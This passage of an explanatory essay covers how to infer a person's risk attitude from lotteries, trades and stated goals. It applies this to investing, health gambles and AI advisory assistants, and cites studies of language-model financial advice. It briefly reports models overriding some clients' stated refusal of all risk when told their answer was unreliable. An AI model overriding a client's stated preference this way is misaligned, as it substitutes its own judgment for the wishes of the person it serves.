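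Myopic loss aversion would also produce this result, and it may explain why Samuelson's colleague turned down a single bet but wanted 100 of them. If a dollar lost counts one and a half times as much as a dollar gained, a single stake of 100 has a subjective value of about −17, while three stakes evaluated together have a value of about +6.

Real investments rarely more than triple or vanish in a single period. In 2017, Beshears and colleagues reduced the possible returns to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10% and let the balance compound. They found no effect. Their project paid participants more than $200,000 in total. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2025), Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger suspected that earlier studies had too few participants to detect a modest effect and had changed several features at once. They recruited 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria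 and varied the returns, the compounding and the number of rounds across six versions of the game.

Students invested more in all six versions when they saw results less often. In the most realistic version, with smaller returns, compounding and 30 rounds, those who saw results every three rounds invested 12 percentage points more of their balance. The effect was smaller in the version closest to the one in which Beshears and colleagues found no effect. Schwaiger and colleagues got similar results with more than 10,000 ways of analysing the data, so the effect seems secure for online games that last about ten minutes and pay a few euros. Beshears and colleagues had also tested real investment funds and week-long delays between rounds, and again found no effect. The student experiment did not include long delays, so it doesn't overturn that result.

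The experiment fits neither the fixed-utility view nor the growth-rate view well. To make their money grow fastest, students should have put about two thirds of their balance into the risky asset when gains and losses compounded, and all of it when they added up. Neither amount should depend much on whether students see results one or three at a time. An assistant that learned a client's η from an app with daily updates could get a higher value than one that used annual statements, even if the client, the investments and the compounding were the same.

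### Savings that do not only compound

The comparison between lotteries and investing also assumes that savings behave like the compounding coin. An untouched investment account does, but many people add to their accounts from wages and later withdraw money to live on. The median client in the Canadian data earned 64,000 Canadian dollars a year and had a portfolio of about 113,000. Someone with that income and portfolio who saved a tenth of their income would add 6,400 a year, slightly more than a 5% return would. Thompson and colleagues counted 3,109 occasions in under five months when a client deposited at least half the value of their existing portfolio. For such clients, portfolio growth depends heavily on deposits that are unrelated to market performance.

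Future wages also act as a cushion. Suppose someone with an η of 3 has $100,000 saved and will certainly add another $200,000 from a secure job. On the table's inputs, they should want 51% of the combined $300,000 in stocks, or about $154,000. That is more than they have, so they should put all their savings in stocks. After retirement, with $300,000 in the account and nothing more to come, they should hold about half in stocks, even though their preferences have not changed. A less secure wage would provide a smaller cushion, especially if the person might lose their job when the stock market fell.

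Withdrawals make the order of returns matter. Without them, $100,000 that falls by 20% and rises by 25% returns to $100,000, whichever year comes first. If a retired person takes out $10,000 at the end of each year, they finish with $77,500 if the bad year comes first and $82,000 if the good year does. A fixed withdrawal is a larger share of a smaller account, so an early loss does lasting harm. Peters and Adamou's method does not cover even steady deposits, so an assistant would have to model deposits and withdrawals directly. Knowing only that a client's money compounds would not be enough to decide how cautious to be.

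Many other financial decisions are close to one-off lotteries. A person with $10,000 might pay $60 to insure a $600 phone against a 5% chance of loss. The expected loss is $30, half the price of the insurance, and buying it implies an η of about 22. The person's answers to lotteries with similar stakes may well predict this purchase. If the person chose a retirement portfolio using the same η, they would put only 7% of it in stocks.

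### What automated advisers ask

Robo-advisers, which offer automated investment advice, mostly rely on short questionnaires instead of lotteries or past trades. A digest by the CFA Institute (2019), a professional body for investment managers, notes that some of them ask questions that don't affect the recommendation. Answers that do affect it can depend on the layout of the form. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, asked more than 3,000 experienced American investors how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year. When the largest fall, 40%, was at the bottom of the list, 28% chose it, compared with 39% when it was at the top.

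Yan and colleagues then ran a trial with a Chinese robo-adviser. The company gave 7,141 users its usual questionnaire, randomly listing the answers to each question from boldest to most cautious or the reverse. When the boldest answers came first, 57% of users landed in the highest of five risk categories, compared with 48% when the most cautious came first. Among users who bought the company's managed strategies, those who saw the bold answers first put about 3,280 yuan more into the aggressive strategy, though this estimate is imprecise. The average purchase of managed products was 27,840 yuan. Users who saw the bold answers first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy a managed strategy at all, perhaps because the recommended risk put some of them off.

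In the trial, the company let users buy risky products only if their category was high enough, and its reports suggested a strategy that matched the category. A questionnaire can therefore appear to predict how people invest because it helps determine what they buy. If an assistant later learned from those purchases, it would mistake the effect of the answer order for further evidence of the person's preferences.

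General-purpose language models also depend heavily on the risk tolerance people report. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for portfolios built from 20 products. They fitted simpler statistical models to find which facts about a client best predicted the recommendations. For most of the language models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and the time until the client needed the money counted for much less, and income for very little. For GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, the weight was more evenly spread.

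Because of that reliance, the advice can change when a client's answer does. In the American survey that Bakshi and colleagues used, 41% of people gave a different answer about financial risk two years later. The researchers gave seven recent language models the profiles of 800 of the households, once with the first answer and once with the second, keeping every other fact the same. The recommended share in stocks changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical request changed it by no more than about 4 points. The advice changed most for clients under 40, who have the longest time for their savings to compound.

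The two survey interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so some people may really have changed their minds. But the advice changed by a similar amount when it was based on ratings that people in Basel and Berlin gave six months apart, with no crisis in between. The models' advice also changed about twice as much with the answer as households' actual holdings did. Two of the models recommended no stocks for every client who answered 0 on the scale from 0 to 10, while the actual holdings of similar households implied a stock share of about 26% at that answer. Actual portfolios are not necessarily better, since people can be slow to adjust them, but an assistant that copied the models' rule would treat a single answer on a form as a precise instruction.

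Bakshi and colleagues told the models that the answer was unreliable. This made most models' advice steadier, but it also raised the average stock share from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk, overriding a preference that some of them surely hold. Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, the model asked about a change from the client's earlier answer, and the client either confirmed the change or said it was a mistake. When it was a mistake, the advice differed by only 1.9 points from what it would have been without the error, compared with 33.5 points when the model did not ask. The models still responded fully to changes that the client confirmed. Real clients will often reply less clearly.

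If clients say little about risk, the choice of language model also matters. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that models started from different levels of risk tolerance and adjusted them by different amounts when given an investor's age, wealth and experience.

Some proposed systems would gather richer evidence. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) describes a language model, trained on financial dialogues and investment questionnaires, that estimates a client's attitude to risk from conversation. A second system then uses the estimate to choose the portfolio. In conversation, a client could mention a pension or a coming house purchase, but a model trained on questionnaires could also reproduce the questionnaires' faults.

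Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, propose that a robo-adviser choose each question based on the client's earlier answers. One version uses questions about single gambles, and in the other the client plans for a situation that continues indefinitely. In simulations, well-chosen questions identified the simulated client's preferences much faster than random ones, but Cheng and colleagues have not shown that real clients could answer them. In the second version, the client must give an action for every situation that could arise, and the method assumes that the client chooses the best plan. It also scores a plan by adding up discounted losses from each period, so to learn about compounding savings, a designer would have to write questions in which each result changed the next stake.

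## Whether one-off gambles predict health choices

Health researchers use a one-off lottery called the standard gamble, in which a person imagines risking their life. Suppose someone expects to live ten more years with severe asthma. A treatment would either cure them for those ten years or kill them at once. An interviewer varies the odds until the person finds the treatment just as good as living with asthma. If that happens at a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death, the researchers value severe asthma at 0.90 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

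### From a risk of death to a value for an illness

Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, sets out the reasoning behind that number. The utility of living T years in health state Q is H(Q) × G(T), where H is the value of the state and G is the value of the length of time. Full health has an H of 1, and death has a utility of 0. If p is the chance of a cure at which the person is indifferent, then

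H(asthma) × G(10) = p × G(10) + (1 − p) × 0

The value of ten years cancels out, which leaves H(asthma) = p.

Health economists multiply such values by time to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. Over ten years, curing a condition valued at 0.77 gains 2.3 quality-adjusted life years, but only 1.9 if the condition is valued at 0.81.

The time trade-off method values the same illness without any gamble. The person chooses between ten years with asthma and a shorter time in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good to them, asthma gets a value of 8/10, or 0.80. This calculation assumes that every year of life is worth the same.

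Someone who gave both of these answers would fit the usual pattern, in which the standard gamble gives the higher value. *Comparison of direct and indirect methods of estimating health state utilities* (Arnold, Girling and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 32 studies and found averages of 0.81 for the standard gamble and 0.77 for the time trade-off. The averages come from partly different patients, because many of the studies used only one method. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) collected six comparisons in which the same people answered both kinds of question.

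| Who answered | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 59 Norwegian patients with chronic lung disease | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 500 South Korean adults, about 46 imagined health states | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 343 Chinese patients with psoriasis | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 57 Norwegian patients with epilepsy | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 477 short-sighted Chinese patients | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 442 short-sighted Chinese patients | 0.93 | 0.96 |

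The two methods differ little on average, but they can give very different values for the same person. Among the patients with psoriasis, 95% should have a time trade-off value between 0.50 below and 0.44 above their standard gamble value. An assistant that replaced one method with the other could therefore badly misjudge a particular patient.

### What the gap reveals about attitudes to risk

Economists traditionally attribute the gap to the curvature of G. People who value later years less than earlier ones will give up distant years fairly easily in the time trade-off but will be reluctant to risk all their years in the gamble. If G(T) is T^(1−η), the isoelastic function with years of life in place of money, the two answers about asthma are consistent when 0.80^(1−η) = 0.90, which gives an η of about 0.53. The review averages of 0.77 and 0.81 give an η of about 0.19.

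Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured this curvature separately in 97 students in Rotterdam. The median for gains in life years corresponds to an η of 0.21, close to the figure from the review. But the typical student also gave a lost year twice as much weight as a gained one, and students did not weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

Both habits affect the standard gamble. Someone who counts losses double, and who sees living with the illness as their starting point, will risk death only if the odds are very good. If they accept a risk of up to 10%, the value of life with asthma to them is 0.9/(0.9 + 2 × 0.1), or 0.82, instead of 0.90. Bleichrodt illustrates the other habit with a person who treats a 70% chance of a cure as if it were 55%. The usual formula would value life with their illness at 0.70, but its value to them is 0.55.

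Bleichrodt also argues that curvature is not the only difference between the standard gamble and the time trade-off, because several studies found that the time trade-off described people's preferences better. The time trade-off assumes that G is a straight line, while the standard gamble makes no assumption about G, so if curvature were the only difference, the standard gamble would always be at least as accurate. Bleichrodt suggests that the time trade-off has errors in both directions that partly cancel out, while the errors in the standard gamble mostly push its values up.

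When Lipman and colleagues corrected each student's answers for all these influences, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. For the mildest of three illnesses, the gap fell from 0.085 to 0.014. However, the corrected values were implausibly low. The mildest illness involved only slight problems with walking and everyday activities, but its corrected value was about 0.5, compared with 0.876 in the Dutch national list. A value of 0.5 implies that, without the distortions, a student would accept an even chance of death to be rid of these problems. The result also depended on how the researchers made the correction, because the gap remained when they fitted standard formulas to the students' answers.

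The length of time in the question also seems to matter, although it should cancel out of the standard gamble. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked British adults to value three forms of osteoarthritis over either ten years or the participants' own estimates of how long they had left to live. Values tended to be lower with the participants' own estimates.

An assistant can't infer a patient's attitude to risk from a single standard gamble. A patient who accepts only a 2% risk of death from an operation might find their illness easy to live with, or might find it miserable but be terrified of the operation. These two patients need different advice about a safe but inconvenient treatment.

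### Small risks that people take many times

Many health decisions involve a small risk that a person takes repeatedly. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so a person who faces a risk q of dying each time has a (1 − q)^n chance of surviving n times.

Suppose a medicine would free the person with asthma from all symptoms for ten years but carried a 1% risk of death at the start of each year. The total risk over the decade would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. This is close to the 10% they accepted in the standard gamble, but the medicine is a better bet because most of those who died would first have some healthy years. On average, a patient would get 9.5 healthy years, compared with 9 from the gamble. If every year counts equally, the person should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.9%, or roughly 18% over the decade. An assistant that treated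 10% as a ceiling on total risk would therefore reject medicines that this patient should want.

Under the fixed-utility view, an assistant needs only this calculation to get from a one-off answer to a repeated decision. But people may not reason this way, especially when each risk is tiny. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used this idea in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 over fifty years, which raised the risk to about one in a hundred for death and one in three for at least one disabling injury.

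Over 40,000 trips, the effort of buckling up and the risk are both about 40,000 times as large as on one trip, so the lifetime figures shouldn't change whether someone with consistent preferences thinks the belt is worth the trouble. A person who changes their mind on hearing the lifetime figure may have been treating the risk on a single trip, one in 3.5 million, as zero.

Slovic and colleagues tested the two descriptions on 79 people, mostly students.

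| | Told the risk per trip | Told the risk over 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their use of seat belts | 10% (4 of 41) | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The numbers alone may not have caused these differences. The researchers told the first group that the risk was so small that seat belts were "just not necessary", and told the second that wearing them was "quite important". A fair test would give both groups the same advice, or none. The study also measured only what people said they would do. Slovic and colleagues doubted that the effect would last, since every safe trip rewards a driver for not wearing a belt.

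They had stronger evidence from an earlier experiment that people neglect small probabilities. Players ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500, and each hazard had an expected loss of $495. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have lost them the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. A risk-averse person with a fixed utility function should want the first policy more than the second, because it removes a larger swing in wealth for the same price. An observer who saw only the decisions about the rare hazard would conclude that most players were willing to risk losing their farms.

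### One patient or a thousand

A public safety official can look at 40,000 trips by one driver or one trip each by 40,000 drivers, and doctors have a similar choice. According to Nautilus' *Bias in the ER*, the psychologist Amos Tversky described Samuelson's bet to a young doctor, Donald Redelmeier, and asked him for a medical equivalent. Redelmeier offered the example of doctors treating patients one at a time, even though they see the same illness repeatedly.

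In a 1990 study by Redelmeier and Tversky, doctors who considered a single patient were more likely to order an additional test, and less likely to bring up organ donation, than doctors who considered a group of similar patients. In one scenario, a risky treatment for a blood condition would help on average, and students recommended it more often for one woman than for many. Samuelson's colleague had the opposite preference, refusing one bet but wanting a hundred. Redelmeier and Tversky thought it "odd to endorse a treatment for every case and reject it in general".

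Later researchers failed to reproduce the result with the blood condition. DeKay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000), in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, gave the scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors. The original study had described the risks to one woman as probabilities and the risks to many as numbers of patients, so they varied the wording and the number of patients separately. Neither significantly affected how strongly people recommended the treatment. When they reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw a clearer set of response options recommended treatment more often for the group, the opposite of the original finding. They conclude that the reported differences "are not robust". Hux, Levinton and Naylor (1994) likewise found no difference between doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug to one patient and to recommend it in a guideline.

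One possible reason is that people don't let one patient's gain make up for another's loss. A gambler who wins $200 five times and loses $100 five times ends up with $500 more. If five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two, the net gain is 40 years, but the second five are still worse off. People who refuse to add up years across patients have no reason to decide differently for a group than for one patient.

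When one patient has the same treatment several times, good results can offset bad ones. In 1992, Redelmeier and Tversky found that doctors and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment for chronic knee pain when the patient would have it repeatedly instead of once. This result bears much more directly on repeated gambles than the comparison between one patient and many. But relief adds up across treatments, so the study resembles the adding coin and can't show whether people become more cautious when one bad result makes the next one worse.

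### What carries over from the money experiments

The Copenhagen experiments could test for an η of 1 because money has a natural unit and the researchers controlled how it grew. Health has no agreed unit that compounds. A doctor can measure kidney function, which a disease might reduce by a tenth every year, but a fall from 90% to 45% of normal may cause few symptoms, while a fall from 20% to 10% can lead to dialysis. A logarithmic scale treats these losses as equal because each is a loss of half, but few patients would consider them equally bad.

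Years of life have a unit, but applying an η of 1 to them gives absurd results. An η of 1 means logarithmic utility, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Since immediate death leaves zero years, a person with this η for their remaining years would refuse any treatment that might kill them at once, as would a person with any higher η. Yet the average standard gamble value of 0.81 corresponds to accepting a 19% risk of death. If the Vanguard clients would accept any risk of immediate death, their average η of 2.9 for money can't also be their η for remaining years. An assistant could avoid the infinity by including the years a patient has already lived, but its advice would then depend on the choice to include them.

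Death poses a further problem for the growth-rate view. Peters and Adamou prefer whichever option is almost certain to be ahead after enough time, but everyone eventually dies, so their criterion can't rank one way of living above another. The Kelly rule is also hard to apply, because a gambler can stake a quarter of their money but a patient can't stake a quarter of their life on an operation. Patients can sometimes take a lower dose or wait, but many treatments are all or nothing.

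The same person may also approach money and health risks differently. In both the Dutch panel and the 2026 Copenhagen experiment, people's choices between money gambles had little or no relation to the risks they took, or said they would take, in areas such as health. Noisy measures could have hidden some relationship in both studies. Even so, neither result justifies an assistant inferring how much medical risk a patient wants from their choices between money gambles.

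Experiments with AI systems have done little to fill this gap. Ellis and Huang tested how well their agents predicted choices between money lotteries. Sun and colleagues used a medical triage task to measure the models' own willingness to take risks. Neither experiment had an AI system predict a patient's treatment choices, whether one-off or repeated.

A designer could use the asthma example to test such a system. Patients would answer the standard gamble and then say what yearly risk they would accept from the medicine. For a patient who accepted a 10% risk in the gamble, a system that assumed a fixed utility function and equal value for every year would predict a limit of about 1.9% a year. A patient who treated 10% as their limit for total risk would accept at most about 1.05% a year. One who ignored small probabilities might accept 3% a year, which compounds to a 26% risk of death over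 the decade, and then change their mind on seeing the total.

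## Which choices an assistant should learn from when they disagree

Suppose a client's lottery answers imply an η of 3. In a trading app, the same client borrows to hold stocks worth three times their account balance. When an assistant asks what they want, they say "steady growth". Under the earlier assumptions about stock returns, these three pieces of evidence point to very different portfolios.

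| What the assistant goes by | η | Share in stocks | Typical yearly growth, relative to the safe investment | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery answers | 3 | 51% | +2.2% | 9% |
| Fastest growth | 1 | 154% | +3.9% | 28% |
| Trades | 0.5 | 300% | +0.4% | 54% |

"Steady growth" rules out the last row but doesn't settle which of the other two to choose, because one is steadier and the other grows faster.

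Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask which of a user's preferences an AI agent should follow. They distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which best explain what people do. They add deep preferences, which would best serve a person's deeper values.

### Four things an assistant could follow

A client answering a lottery question knows the odds, so a mistaken forecast or a run of luck can't explain the choice. An assistant can also collect these answers quickly, and Ellis and Huang found that they predicted new lottery choices slightly better than written instructions did. But Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting a model to choices between hypothetical lotteries. They point out that Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious at higher stakes only when the money was real. An assistant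 that asks hypothetical questions could therefore miss some of a client's caution about large sums.

Some researchers already use lottery answers to describe long-term investors. *InvestAlign* (2025), a project on making language models decide as investors do, describes an investor in its prompts by a single number, the chance of winning $20 that the investor likes as much as a sure $6. The model then has to invest for ten years, with a deposit that returns 4% a year and a stock that returns 7% with a volatility of 17%.

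Converting such an answer into an η would be risky. If x in the isoelastic formula is the prize money, an investor who needs a 50% chance of the $20 has an η of 0.42, which implies holding about 245% of their wealth in the stock. An investor with an η of 1 or more would need a 100% chance, because an outcome of zero would be infinitely bad. Any answer below 100%, however cautious, therefore implies an η below 1 and a stock share above 104%, the share that maximises growth, so the question can't be used to identify investors who should hold less than that.

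Clatterbuck and colleagues consider trades more valid evidence because they involve real money and are the same kind of action that the assistant will take. But a trading record does not show which alternatives the client considered, so an assistant could infer a preference from a comparison that the client never made. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking the client after a trade how satisfied they were with it. Asking before the result is known would be better, since a lucky gain can make a bad decision feel satisfying.

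People can state aims that no trade reveals, such as a plan to retire early. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour a simple method in which people rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The developer then sorts them into five classes, each with its own ready-made agent. In the paper's example, the agent for people who answer 0 or 1 gets its user to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the agent for those who answer 9 or 10 allows one hour. Each agent can then learn from its user's choices, but only within one area, so that choices about flights don't affect how it invests.

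Such ratings are coarse, and language models do not always act on them. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), where several language-model agents debate which shares to buy, one agent recommended selling a company's shares when told to be risk-averse and buying them when told to be risk-neutral. When told to be risk-seeking, it gave almost the same output as when told to be risk-neutral. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites further evidence that models follow an assigned personality inconsistently, especially when its preferences are uncommon.

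The choice of model can also affect whether an assistant relies more on a person's choices or their instructions. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both. When the two pointed to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Two assistants with the same information could therefore treat a client differently when the client's instructions and choices conflict.

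The last candidate is the choice the client would make if they understood compounding. It comes close to what Clatterbuck and colleagues call deep preferences, and it is what a good human adviser tries to find out. It is clearly appealing if exponential growth bias explains the client's borrowing. However, nobody has observed this choice, so the assistant has to guess it, and the guess may come from the designer's theory. For example, an assistant built on the growth-rate view would conclude that every well-informed client wants an η of 1.

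### When a correction overrides a preference

Two clients could borrow to hold 300% of their wealth in stocks for different reasons. One believes that a gain of 50% and a loss of 50% cancel out, when together they lose a quarter of the money. The other understands the odds and has an η of 0.5. Over 30 years, this portfolio typically ends with about 1.1 times as much as the safe investment, but a few enormous fortunes raise its average to about 90 times as much. The second client wants a chance at one of those fortunes. If the assistant moves both clients to a less risky portfolio, it helps the first but overrides what the second wants.

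How bad that would be depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings. The bet pays off and leaves the client slightly richer than safe investments would have. If a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing they value. But if the client also cares about the risks people take with their money, the bet harmed them even though it succeeded.

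Philosophers disagree in a similar way about people who decide for others. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three positions, which they take from the philosopher Johanna Thoma:

- **Deferential:** the agent should adopt the client's attitude to risk.
- **Required:** some outside standard fixes the right attitude, whatever the client or the agent prefers.
- **Permissive:** the agent may use any reasonable attitude, including its own.

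An assistant that always maximised growth would follow a required standard instead of deferring to the client. Deference fits best when the client cares about risk for its own sake, or when the assistant acts as the client's representative. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards a menu of agents with limits that developers set, partly because some clients would choose reckless agents.

They also suggest that AI agents could weaken the case for caution by making the same kind of choice many times, since many people, like Samuelson's colleague, would refuse one favourable bet but accept a hundred. This reasoning applies when gains and losses add. But with the compounding coin, an agent that made a hundred tosses in a day and staked everything on each would usually ruin its client sooner.

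An assistant can distinguish a mistake from a preference by showing the client what their choice leads to and asking again. It should give the earlier trades less weight if the client changes the choice, but it has much less reason to call the choice an error if the client keeps it. The explanation has to be balanced, because describing only the losses from borrowing would push every client towards caution. The assistant should also show a client who holds almost no stocks how much growth they are giving up.

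### Fitting the evidence together

Sometimes the conflict disappears once the assistant models the client's whole situation. It can estimate one utility function together with a model of the environment as follows:

1. Describe what the client owns and expects to earn, how long they will invest and how each result changes the next choice.
2. For each candidate utility function, work out the best plan. Lazzati and Metelli do this by attaching a running total to each situation and applying the utility function only to the final total, so that the plan can depend on past winnings.
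3. Compare each plan with the client's lottery answers and trades, allow for slips, and give more weight to the functions that fit both.

Suppose the trading account contains $5,000 and the client has another $95,000 in safe deposits. Three times the account balance is $15,000, or 15% of everything they own, which implies an η of about 10. The client looked reckless in the app, but in this case they are more cautious with their total wealth than their lottery answers suggested. If the account contains everything they own, a single η can explain the implied values of 3 and 0.5 only if many of the choices are treated as mistakes.

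The assistant can then fit a second model, with one η for lotteries and another for trades. This model always fits the data at least as well as the first, because the two values can be equal. So the assistant should fit both models to some of the choices and compare how well they predict the rest. If it has seen few trades by this client, it can start from the typical difference between other people's η for lotteries and for trades, and adjust from there.

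A better prediction would show that the client behaves differently in the two settings but not why, so the assistant couldn't use it to decide which value to honour.

### Choosing the next question

The assistant can often learn more from one well-chosen question than from many old choices. Cheng and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing such questions:

1. List the possible risk attitudes and give them equal weight.
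2. After each answer, calculate its regret under every attitude on the list, meaning how much worse the answer is than the best one for a person with that attitude.
3. Reduce the weights in proportion to e^(−k × total regret), where k controls how fast the learner rules attitudes out.
4. Take the two attitudes with the most weight and find the question on which their best answers differ and each would make the other's answer most costly.
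5. Ask that question and repeat.

An assistant can use a question to distinguish people by their attitude to risk only if the options have at least three possible outcomes between them. With only two, everyone favours the option with the better chance of the good outcome, whatever their attitude to risk.

Cheng and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated client, with 36 possible attitudes and 500 possible questions about single gambles. Choosing questions at random, the slower method, took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right attitude. A higher k sped up learning but could make the procedure identify the wrong attitude.

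When the client's true attitude was not on the list, the procedure selected the nearest one as the true one. This is a serious problem for the question of compounding, because if each attitude on the list has a fixed η across settings, the learner could become certain of a wrong answer. The list should therefore include attitudes whose η changes when gains and losses compound.

Price and Connaughton studied how long a growth maximiser takes to stand out from other players. They simulated five players, with risk aversion parameters of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, under five rules that ranged from adding to compounding. In each round, a player chose between a known change in wealth and a random one. The researchers ran the game 100,000 times and compared the players' wealth after 30 and 300 rounds.

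The distributions of wealth overlapped less after 300 rounds than after 30, and the growth maximisers did best overall. But some bolder players got lucky and finished richer, and Price and Connaughton give no single number of rounds that is enough. Under every rule except compounding, players' choices also converge as they get richer, which adds to the difficulty.

An observer can tell players' preferences apart much faster from their choices than from their wealth, which also depends on luck. In the earlier model of noisy choices, people with an η of 0.4 accept a gamble 59% of the time and people with an η of 1 accept it 11% of the time. At those rates, about six answers would usually be enough to favour the right value by 19 to 1, if the mistakes in them were independent. Real people may remember and repeat an earlier answer, so the assistant should vary the questions.

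### Showing where a plan leads

A question about compounding is useful only if the client understands the options. The assistant can simulate each plan many times and ask the client to choose between the distributions of final wealth, rather than ask for an opinion about a percentage. The table compares two plans for a client who starts with $1,000 and tosses the compounding coin 100 times, staking a fixed share of their wealth on each toss.

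| Result | Stake 25% | Stake 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky (44 heads) | $490 | $16 |
| Typical (50 heads) | $1,860 | $460 |
| Lucky (56 heads) | $7,100 | $13,100 |
| Very lucky (62 heads) | $27,100 | $373,000 |
| Chance of finishing with less than $1,000 | 31% | 62% |

About one player in seven does at least as badly as the unlucky result, and about as many do at least as well as the lucky one. Only about one in a hundred gets 62 heads or more, but leaving out that row would hide the main reason to stake 62%.

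Investors already see simpler displays. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the investment firm Charles Schwab that shows how three model portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one would have turned it into about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. The table covers only one period, when stocks did well, and doesn't show how much results could have varied, so it may make the aggressive portfolio look safer over the long run than it is.

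There is some evidence that people choose differently when they see several rounds combined. In a study by Schwaiger and colleagues, students invested more when they saw their results three rounds at a time. But a client who takes more risk after seeing such a display may not be happier with the outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the possibility that some people would be most satisfied with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own, and call for research on satisfaction and trust. A useful experiment would randomly assign investors to see either one-year or 30-year distributions, then ask them after both good and bad years whether they still wanted the portfolio they had chosen.

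### Two models and one more question

Suppose the client with $1,000 has given lottery answers that imply an η of 0.4. The assistant considers two models equally likely:

- **Fixed model:** η is 0.4 in every setting, so the client should stake 62% of their wealth on each toss of the compounding coin.
- **Changing model:** η is 0.4 for one-off lotteries and 1 when gains and losses compound, so the client should stake 25%.

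Both models give the same probability to any answer about a one-off lottery, so the assistant cannot learn which model is right by asking more of those questions.

The assistant can separate the two models by showing the client the table of results and asking which plan they prefer. Suppose people choose the plan that suits them nine times out of ten. If the client picks the 25% stake, the probability of the changing model rises from 50% to 90%. If the client makes a similar choice in a second question with a different coin, it rises to almost 99%. Picking the 62% stake would favour the fixed model just as strongly.

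A client with an η of 2 would also choose 25% over 62%, so that choice does not prove that η is 1. The next question should compare 25% with about 12%, the best stake for an η of 2.

The assistant can calculate what each mistake would cost before the client answers. The table shows the certainty equivalent of 100 tosses under each model.

| Stake on each toss | If the fixed model is right | If the changing model is right |
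|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,700 | $1,860 |
| 40% | $3,860 | $1,490 |
| 62% | $4,710 | $460 |

The philosopher Lara Buchak, whose rule Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, proposes that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a driver finds that the rear seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing the belts, but not to repair them and arrive late. If we consider only these two models, following her rule means staking 25%.

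Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also suffer from missing a gain. If the fixed model is right, staking only 25% on a single toss costs the client the equivalent of $6, while a 62% stake costs $14 if the changing model is right. An assistant that wanted to limit the worst mistake would stake about 40%, which costs the client about $2 under either model.

Some language models already become more cautious when they choose for people. In the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues, every model that distinguished between recipients was at least as cautious for a human as for itself or another AI system. When the tokens were worth money to the human, Gemini 3.8 Flash became even more cautious. But some models made no distinction in the basic test, so designers who want a cautious default can't assume a model will have one.

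In this example, the assistant should usually wait. Skipping one toss costs the client the equivalent of about $16 if the fixed model is right and $6 if the changing model is right, and one answer from the client would let the assistant choose much better. If it has permission to bet and can't reach the client in time, a 25% stake is easier to defend than 40%, because the client might be more cautious than either model implies. Someone with an η of 2 is indifferent between a 25% stake and not playing, but a 40% stake costs them the equivalent of about $12 on each toss.
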